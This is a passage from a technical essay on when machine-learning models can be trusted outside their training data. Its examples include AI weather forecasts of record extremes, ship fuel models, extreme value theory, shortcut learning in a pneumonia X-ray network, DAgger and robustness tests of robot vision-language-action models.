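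The model could transfer what it had learned about strong storms from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data only for the western Pacific, forecasts there were much better than when they removed them for every ocean. For three of 13 storms, the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. This fits the earlier distinction between features that determine the label and features that don't, because the model had seen this kind of storm before, just not in this ocean.

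### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of real records on a much larger scale. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 cells and found the highest and lowest values for each cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, 162,751 observations broke heat records, 32,991 broke cold records and 53,345 broke wind records. Many of these came from single events that affected neighbouring cells.

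Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over the whole year. On record-breaking observations, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which an observation broke the record, as if the forecast had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a structural failure to extrapolate.

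Tests on individual events had given mixed results. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, 2025) studied three events and found that AI models did not consistently beat the best physical model, although they generally did on benchmarks. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

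### Does the pattern prove a failure to extrapolate?

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. Developers train these AI models to minimize squared error, which makes the best forecast an average over possible outcomes. HRES produces one physically possible outcome rather than an average.

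Suppose July afternoons somewhere average 30°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, and a physical model's run gives the true temperature plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error moves the run's temperature a fifth of the way back to 30°C. Its typical error over all days is 1.8°C, compared with 2°C for the raw run. But on a day that reaches 42°C, it is on average 2.4°C too low, and its typical error rises to 2.9°C, while the raw run's is still 2°C. At 46°C, it is on average 3.2°C too low. The adjusted forecast is therefore better overall but worse on record-hot days, and it underestimates more as the temperature rises. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, which arises in this example without any failure to extrapolate.

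It probably doesn't explain all of their results. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on events where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, instead of events where a record was observed. The adjusted forecast in the calculation above would win that comparison, but HRES still won. HRES also separated record from non-record events better when they varied the level at which a forecast counted as a record, a test that is less sensitive to a uniform understatement. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts by the information they contained instead of their raw values, and found GraphCast ahead of HRES on every kind of record tested. This measures potential accuracy, which users get only if someone can correct the raw forecasts in advance.

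Probabilistic forecasts avoid much of the dispute, because each system produces many possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two probabilistic AI models with the European Centre's physical ensemble over all land areas in 2022. They evaluated the forecast probability of a heat record with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if a record was set, 0 if not).

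| Forecasts | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The uncorrected physical ensemble was a weak baseline because its forecasts were too similar to one another, but the AI models also scored better than the corrected version. Their probabilities were also accurate. WeatherNext2 forecast about as many heat records as occurred, while the physical ensemble forecast only about two thirds as many. In a separate test on 178 tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two operational AI models outperformed the physical ensemble by a wider margin near the cyclones than globally.

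Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties, since they learn from the same historical data. The new results for heat count against that expectation, but they cover only one year and one kind of record. Disagreement also remains about the older models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that independent comparisons using different datasets, models, definitions of an extreme and measures of error have reached apparently conflicting conclusions. Physics World reports that the team behind the original study is now testing probabilistic models too.

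The cyclone result still stands. A local record is often a mild form of extrapolation, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, and a network may be able to apply what it learned about heatwaves in one place to another. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms everywhere from the training data, so their network had no similar examples to learn from. Before trusting a learned model with an unprecedented event, we should ask whether its training data contain the same process at that strength anywhere.

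### Ships that slow down

A model can also predict totals accurately but poorly predict what would happen if someone intervened. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) studies this with hourly tracking data and the annual fuel consumption that ships report to the European Union. The main sample contains 2,443 annual records for dry bulk carriers, which transport cargo such as grain and ore.

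The standard engineering formula assumes that engine power rises with the cube of speed. A ship that travels 10% slower needs 0.9³ = 73% of the power but takes 11% longer to cover the same distance, so its main engine should use about 19% less fuel. Kasahara and colleagues trained models on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on 2021. The engineering formula overestimated total fuel by 6.5%, while the machine-learning models were within a few percent. But when the researchers changed every ship's speed at sea in the data, the machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel.

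This difference matters for policy because slower ships save fuel and carbon but keep cargo at sea for longer. The savings exceeded the cost of the delay with the engineering formula's response to speed, but not with the flat response. Models that gave the same total for last year therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether slowing down was worthwhile.

Many of the machine-learning models used trees, which extrapolate flat, but this effect was much too small to explain the nearly flat response to the real data. Kasahara and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing the reported fuel with the engineering formula's output, which removed measurement error and made the correct response known. The tree-based models, especially gradient boosting, then departed from the correct curve near the ends of the speed range.

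Measurement error was the second possible explanation. The tracking data record a ship's speed over the ground, while drag depends on its speed through the water, and nobody records how much growth has accumulated on the hull. Correcting for ocean currents had almost no effect. The researchers then added random 15% errors to each simulated ship's drag and engine efficiency, independently of its speed, and the estimated response stayed at the correct level. Errors linked to speed could still distort the estimate, since the operator of an inefficient ship may choose to sail more slowly. When the simulated link was as strong as real data on operators suggest, most models stayed close to the correct response. Neither explanation fully accounts for the failure, and its cause is still unknown.

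The engineering formula may also be the wrong standard for these speeds. In another test, Kasahara and colleagues split the dry bulk data by speed relative to the ship's rated speed, trained on three quarters of it, and predicted the slowest or fastest quarter. The models that kept the formula's relation between speed and fuel predicted poorly at both ends, while the machine-learning models did considerably better. For container ships, the models tied to the formula extrapolated well. The study also cites earlier work on tankers in which the cube law held near the design speed, but fuel varied less with speed at their usual speeds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that accurate predictions of totals don't determine a model's predicted response to a change, and weaker evidence that the formula's response is the true one.

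### Measuring how far a case lies outside the data

Kasahara and colleagues also measured each test case's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training case, the measure Stanley's software used to compare colours. They counted a case as unusually far from the training data if its distance exceeded that of 95% of the training cases, so about 5% of familiar cases would also qualify.

| Test cases | Unusually far, by the machine-learning model's inputs | Unusually far, by the engineering regression's inputs |
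|---|---:|---:|
| Largest quarter of ships | 45% | 2% |
| Quarter with the longest distances | 13% | 91% |
| Fastest quarter | 3% | 25% |
| All ships 10% faster | 5% | 21% |
| All ships 20% slower | 10% | 23% |

The engineering regression keeps the form of the formula but estimates its coefficients from data. Because each model describes ships by different inputs, the same ships can be close to the training data for one model and far from it for another. This distance was a poor guide to the size of the tree-based models' errors. Measured by those models' inputs, a fleet travelling 10% faster appeared as close to the training data as the training examples themselves, yet the models' predictions barely changed in response to the higher speed.

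A long distance is a reason to examine a prediction, but a short one doesn't establish that it is safe. Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cloud, so it can miss a gap in the middle. It also can't tell whether a model has learned the effect of the variable that someone plans to change. (The section on estimating error covers systems that refuse to predict for distant cases.)

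### Extrapolating to rarer outcomes

Even without a physical law, statistics can justify some extrapolation. Extreme value theory concerns outcomes larger than most or all of those observed, such as the river level a flood wall must withstand. It uses the observations above a high threshold to estimate how quickly still larger values become rare. For most familiar distributions, the amount by which observations exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Engelke and colleagues compare this result, the theory's main one, to the central limit theorem.

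That distribution has a scale σ and a shape γ. If a share τ₀ of observations lies below the threshold, the level that a larger share τ stays below is approximately

Q(τ) = u + (σ/γ) {[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)]^γ − 1}.

For γ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ ln[(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)]. If the shape γ is positive, very large values remain fairly likely, and if it is negative, the values have a maximum.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 independent measurements of a river's flow exceed 100 cubic metres per second, and that the tail above 100 has a scale of 20 and a shape of 0.2. The estimated 99.9% level, which only 0.1% of flows exceed, is then 100 + (20/0.2) × ((0.05/0.001)^0.2 − 1) ≈ 219 cubic metres per second.

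| Shape | 99.9% level | 99.99% level | Maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 219 | 347 | None |
| 0 | 178 | 224 | None |
| −0.2 | 154 | 171 | 200 |

Fifty measurements above the threshold are too few to choose confidently between these rows. If the true shape is 0, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so estimates near 0.2 or −0.2 would be unsurprising. Lowering the threshold would add measurements but include ordinary flows that the approximation may not fit. Choosing a threshold therefore means balancing random error against systematic error, and no choice eliminates either.

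The theory also assumes that future extremes come from the same distribution as past ones. This assumption fails if a warming climate changes the shape of the tail, or if a dam failure causes a flood unlike the rainfall floods in the record, but the formula still returns a precise-looking number.

Extrapolating several variables together requires a further assumption about how often their extremes coincide. Suppose two rivers each exceed a certain level on 1% of days, and both do so on 0.5% of days. If their extremes are asymptotically dependent, meaning that the rivers still tend to flood together at ever higher levels, joint floods become rarer at about the same rate as floods on each river. Both rivers would then exceed their 0.1% levels on about 0.05% of days. If the tendency fades, joint floods become rare much faster. For completely independent rivers, making each flood ten times rarer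 makes a joint flood a hundred times rarer. Data on moderate floods may not be enough to tell which case applies.

### Letting noise reach past the edge

Standard regression assumes y = g(x) + η, where the noise η is added after the function g is applied to the input. Engression, developed by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, instead assumes y = g(x + η). In some cases x + η then falls outside the range of observed inputs, and the labels for those cases reveal what g does there.

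For example, let g(u) = u², with x between 1 and 2 and η between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the labels run from 0 to 4, with a median of 1. At x = 2, they run from 1 to 9, with a median of 4. The highest label at x = 1 equals the median at x = 2, so the largest noise must have the same effect as increasing x by 1. The highest label at x = 2 therefore gives g(3) = 9, even though no observed input is above 2. If the noise were added after applying g, the labels at x = 2 would run from 3 to 5 and contain no information about g(3).

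The method has to learn the whole distribution of labels at each x, because the average alone would hide this pattern. It also requires g to be monotone, so that the highest label corresponds to the largest or smallest noise. Even if the noise is unbounded, a finite sample contains few cases far past the edge. Most importantly, the noise must act on the input. A gauge that becomes less precise at high readings could produce the same spread of labels without providing any information about g beyond x = 2.

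*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* extends the idea to the earlier problem of two drugs that a laboratory has tested only separately. Its model is

y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε)).

Each fⱼ is the separate effect of one input, each gₖ is an interaction, βₖ is a list of weights for the inputs, and ε is random noise that enters before the interaction acts. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are doses of two drugs, and an interaction depends on their sum plus the patient's own sensitivity. A patient with a sensitivity of 0.8 who takes one unit of the first drug then responds like an average patient with a combined dose of 1.8. We can therefore learn the effect of combinations from single-drug trials, provided each dose stays within its tested range.

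The proof requires the sum of the interactions to be strictly monotone in the noise. It doesn't help with the earlier example of y = 0 and y = x₁x₂, where every single-drug patient has the same label and there is no noise to reveal the interaction. Neither the neural networks used in practice nor the original engression software enforces all the assumptions. Developers also have to choose how many interactions to include. Single-drug data may not show whether that choice matters, so it is best to check the choice on at least a few real combinations.

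### How much smoothness is enough

Ordinary smoothness does not limit what a curve can do past the edge of the data. For example, the function that equals x² up to x = 1 and x² + 10e^(−1/(x − 1)) afterwards is continuous at x = 1, as are all its derivatives. Yet at x = 3 it equals about 15, while x² equals 9.

Such cases cannot occur with holomorphic functions. Around every point, a holomorphic function equals a power series, a + bx + cx² + ..., so its exact values on any interval determine how it continues. Many equations in physics and engineering have solutions that are holomorphic functions of their parameters. But the available values are never exact, and small errors grow quickly outside the data.

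We can calculate the worst case for polynomials. Suppose a fitted polynomial of degree n differs from the true one by at most 0.01 everywhere between 0 and 1. At x = 3, the difference can be as large as roughly 0.01 × 9.9ⁿ/2. For a quadratic, that is about 0.5, so the prediction of 9 is still roughly right. For a polynomial of degree 10, it is about 45 million. Adding terms to fit the training data slightly better can therefore make the extrapolation much worse.

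Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, show when a stable result is possible. Most earlier guarantees add a penalty for the distance between the training and target distributions, and this penalty doesn't shrink with more data. Adcock and colleagues train on inputs between −1 and 1 and predict for inputs between −ω and ω. For suitable holomorphic functions, the error falls towards zero as the number m of training cases grows (apart from a term for errors in the labels), in proportion to

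(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p).

Here p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means faster learning. If every input has the same range, the main condition is

[(ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1] × B < ε.

B adds up how far the function is from being smooth in each input, and ε is a fixed allowance. The contributions to B must also shrink quickly enough from one input to the next. With p = 1/2, the error falls almost in proportion to 1/m. Predicting 10% past the edge (ω = 1.1) then requires B to be less than 0.36ε. Predicting at twice the training range (ω = 2) requires B to be less than 0.02ε, so the function must be about 18 times smoother by this measure.

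The condition can allow different distances for different inputs. If later inputs have less and less influence, predictions can extend much further beyond the training range in those inputs, which Adcock and colleagues call a "blessing of high dimensionality". The guarantee applies to polynomials and to families of tanh networks built to approximate them, so it doesn't cover every network a developer might train. In one of their experiments, however, an ordinary network that estimated the weight of an aircraft wing became more accurate outside its training range as the training data increased.

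The smoothness assumption fails wherever the process has a threshold. A river that overtops its banks spreads across the floodplain, and measurements taken while it was within its banks don't determine how its level rises afterwards. Training data from below a threshold can't show that it exists, so the case for smoothness has to come from knowledge of the process.

### Building in a physical law

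Where that knowledge includes an equation, developers can fix the part of the prediction that must extrapolate and learn the rest. Kasahara and colleagues built such hybrids for ships by multiplying the engineering formula by a learned correction:

fuel = formula(speed, draft, engine) × correction(size, age, distance, trips).

The correction does not use speed or anything calculated from it. Suppose the formula predicts 1,000 tonnes of fuel at a ship's current speed and 810 tonnes at a speed 10% lower, and the correction is 0.94. The hybrid then predicts 940 and 761 tonnes, still a 19% reduction. When the researchers let the correction use speed, it relearned part of the weaker relation between speed and fuel in the data, and the hybrid's predicted fuel use changed less with speed.

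This design assumes that the correction remains valid at the new speed. For instance, if slower ships accumulate more growth on their hulls, a correction learned at today's speeds will be too low. The hybrid also keeps any error in the formula's response to speed, however much data the developers collect. No hybrid predicted totals more accurately than the corresponding model without a learned correction.

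Weather forecasters can also use a physical model to simulate extremes missing from the historical record. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, and they report that FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones. A network trained on simulated extremes no longer has to extrapolate to them, but it inherits the simulator's errors, which nobody can check against an event that has never occurred.

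A physical law can also be imposed as a single restriction. Kasahara and colleagues estimated how an engine's efficiency changes with its load in the engineering regression. Without restrictions, the regression predicted totals well but missed most of the response to speed. When they required efficiency to peak at 78% of full power, as in the engineering formula, the regression came close to the formula's response and was still nearly unbiased on totals. But a statistical test rejected the restriction, and correcting for the resistance of waves cut the predicted saving from slowing down to about a third of its earlier size. Recording fuel use while some ships deliberately sail more slowly would provide the missing labels.

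## Finding cues that hold only where the labels were collected

A model of a suitable form can still fail in the target region if it relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the labelled region but not in the target region. For example, the colour that identified a track near an off-road robot could belong to rocks farther ahead. Similarly, a professor's endorsement misled probes for truth in language models. Held-out cases from the labelled region can't expose a shortcut.

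### An X-ray classifier that used the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues give one of the clearest examples in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

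The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the network ranked the two hospitals' X-rays much better when they were mixed together than it ranked either hospital's alone (AUC 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH).

The mixture was easier because the hospital predicted the label. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one orders 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital, and random guessing orders half of those correctly. The AUC should therefore be about 0.86, and Zech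 and colleagues measured 0.861.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

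To test whether a network would exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
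| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. But Indiana's data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about ±0.09. With the original data, the network trained on both hospitals also did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one (0.725 and 0.756). The study is therefore very strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score, but weaker evidence that it made the network worse elsewhere.

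Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of those from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network distinguished the two departments' images without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

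### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the hospital example, the shortcut made predictions more accurate in the labelled region, so any training method that rewards accuracy would favour it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which the shortcut and the right cue predict the labels about equally well in the labelled data. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out error. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights.

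One test is to train the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. In one study, fifty copies of a standard image network had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images could differ by five points on the pixelated ones, and ordinary accuracy did little to predict which copy would do better. A larger network, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate, but its standard deviation was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary ones.

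D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medicine. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

The seed can also affect how heavily a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions performed about equally well on the test, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. Each version then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model that didn't associate the job with either gender would, on average, give both pairs the same similarity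 score. The correlation between the difference in scores and the real share of women in each job was about 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others.

One simple check is to retrain the model with different random seeds and compare the copies' predictions in the target region, which requires no labels there. If the copies disagree, the training data haven't determined the answer in that region. Copies that agree may all rely on the same shortcut, as copies of the pneumonia network probably would.

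Since those two studies, developers have moved to models pretrained on much larger collections, but the 2026 tests of language-model probes showed that pretraining hasn't eliminated shortcuts. Tests from 2025 and 2026 on pretrained models that control robots give more detailed evidence. The consequences are worse in robots because one error can lead to another.

### Why small errors compound when a model acts

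A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one X-ray has no effect on the next X-ray. In imitation learning, developers train a policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does, to reproduce an expert's actions. All the labelled cases come from situations the expert got into, so if the expert is a careful driver, there are no examples of how to get back onto the road after leaving it.

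Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere no demonstrator ever went, and every step from then on costs 1. An error at step 1 costs T, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + ... + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

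With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the total cost is about 5, compared with 0.1 if errors had no lasting effect. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the cost to about 20. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general upper bound of εT² in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the cost does grow with T² in some problems.

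The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of no more than

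uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action can send the robot over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again of order T².

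The guarantee also requires the expert to give correct answers for situations they would never have got into. Some policy of the chosen type has to fit all the collected situations well, otherwise ε′ is large. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the learning algorithm must do nearly as well over those rounds as the best fixed policy would have. To ensure this, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which simple linear models can have but deep networks generally don't. The robot also has to make its mistakes in the real world, or in a good simulator, before anyone can label them.

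Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitating policy often got stuck up against one. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the policy learned to escape.

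### Moving, relighting and rewording a robot's task

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build one from a network pretrained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations. Many report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for unnoticeably small changes in the objects' starting positions. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good performance outside the labelled region.

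Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks more substantially and tested three models, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original ones. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, success fell to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, and to 38% for the newer π0.5. In other trials, they swapped the bottle of salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood.

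The robot also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, but this is harder to interpret because nonsense has no correct response. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a better test by asking for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. If each training scene comes with only one task, a policy can ignore the instruction without losing accuracy in training.

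Fei and colleagues also tested ten models while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
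| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

A new starting pose puts the arm, from the first step, in a situation that no demonstrator visited, so the theory of compounding errors predicts the large drops in that row. Fei and colleagues call the camera changes modest, but they moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. Nobody can say how large a change in lighting would be equivalent, so the table doesn't establish which cue the models depend on most.

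They also describe the models as largely insensitive to language, but rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points across the ten models. The description fits OpenVLA-OFT better, since it lost only 16 points and did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction.

Testing one change at a time can also understate the problem. If one change preserves 80% of a model's successes and another preserves 60%, independent effects would leave 48% when both occur. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than such a calculation predicts.

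Policies from 2026 do better on the same tests but have similar weaknesses. The best of the 2025 models had an overall success rate of 69.6% on the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark without training on its variations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a newer model, also without that training, compared with 96.8% on the original LIBERO. That model's success rate was 94.9% under new lighting, 65.7% from new camera viewpoints and 60.8% from new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own policy and 98.2% on the original tasks. Across six models, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found average success rates of 95% under new lighting, 58% with camera changes and 60% with changes to the robot. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), eight models averaged 45% success at the largest camera displacement.

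A broader set of changes still halves the success of some current models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed movements and faulty readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that scored 95% on undisturbed tasks scored 57% and 50% on the disturbed ones. When distracting text was added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% of its normal success, although it kept about two thirds under every other change to the wording. Five of the seven models kept at least 60% of theirs even with the distracting text. These differences look like underspecification, but the models differ in design and training data as well as seed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

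### Training in more places

These failures don't show whether robots need a different kind of model or just more varied training data. There is good evidence that variety helps. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), the gap between a policy's score in new environments and the maximum score shrank approximately as a power law in the number of training environments. Adding demonstrations while keeping the number of environments and objects fixed produced no such clear pattern. Someone with time for 1,000 demonstrations is therefore probably better off recording them in many kitchens than in one.

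The paper suggests using these laws to predict results with more data. This is also extrapolation, and each curve has only six points. For example, if the gap is 0.4 with four training environments and 0.2 with 16, a power law through those two points predicts a gap of 0.05 with 256. A curve that levels off at 0.1 can pass through the same points but predicts 0.11. The paper acknowledges that some error may remain however much data developers collect, but six points are too few to estimate how much.

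*π0.5* (2025) aims mainly to make home robots generalize to new places. It tests the model only in environments absent from the training data, using mock homes for comparisons and three real homes for the final evaluation. Of the three models tested in LIBERO-PRO, only π0.5 sometimes succeeded after the objects moved. It also had the highest success rate under disturbance in LIBERO-MOR, at 63%. Zhou and colleagues credit both its more diverse training data and its larger architecture, but neither benchmark can separate their effects.

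Fei and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by further training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated system made the training and test scenes, so the gains mostly reflect a larger labelled region. The test doesn't measure how the model would handle a kind of change that the system never produces.

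Training on data that varies in one respect doesn't guarantee that a policy will be robust to changes in another. Despite its varied training, π0.5 lost 16 percentage points when *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested it with unfamiliar camera positions, while a policy designed for adjustable cameras lost less than one point. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) took policies trained on several camera views and tested them on a real robot with the camera in a new position. A policy trained in the ordinary way on the mixed views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand. Adding a requirement for consistent actions across views raised this to 14.

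### Varying the suspected cue

The most direct way to find a shortcut is to change a cue and leave everything that determines the label alone:

1. List cues that could predict the label for reasons that won't hold in the target region, such as the hospital, the scanner or an object's usual position.
2. Change one of them in cases with known answers, for example by moving the object or replacing the background.
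3. Compare the model's results on each case before and after the change.
4. If they differ, break the link between the cue and the label in the training data, and test again.

For the pneumonia network, the fourth step was to give both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia. This lowered the internal AUC to 0.739, but it then agreed with the AUC from Indiana.

Comparing individual cases can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran 80 household tasks with and without each disturbance. Under the strongest lighting change, successes fell only from 59 to 57, but ten tasks that had succeeded now failed and eight that had failed now succeeded. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and repeating the undisturbed runs would show how many to expect. Under the strongest blur, all 59 tasks that had succeeded failed.

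This method can't detect a cue that nobody thinks to change, such as the reversed black and white in one department's X-rays. It also works poorly on cues that are spread across the whole input or that no one can alter without changing the label.

### Paying for labels where models disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. It needs unlabelled cases from the target region and a few labels for them:

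1. Train several models to fit the labelled data, with an added reward for making different predictions on the unlabelled target cases.
2. Find the target cases on which they disagree most.
3. Obtain correct labels for a few of those cases.
4. Keep the model that predicts them best.

Suppose every patient with pneumonia in the labelled X-rays has cloudy lungs and a portable-scanner mark, and nobody else has either. One model could use the lungs and another the mark, and both would be perfect on held-out cases. At a new hospital, 1,000 unlabelled X-rays include 100 with cloudy lungs and no mark, and 200 with a mark and clear lungs. The models disagree on those 300. If a doctor labels ten of them and the first model is right every time, it is clearly the better choice. Ten X-rays chosen at random from all 1,000 would include only about three on which the models disagree.

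The first step rewards disagreement because ordinary retraining with new seeds may produce ten models that all use the mark. Lee and colleagues report that their method performed much better than earlier ones when the labelled data gave little indication of which cue was right.

The method fails if the mark and the cloudy lungs also occur together in every target case, because the two models then never disagree. It also fails if none of the models has learned the right cue, because even the best of them is then wrong. Finally, the method needs someone who can supply the labels. A doctor can do this for an X-ray, but if no expert can answer the question, the disagreements would show only that the answer is uncertain.

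### Collecting labels in several environments

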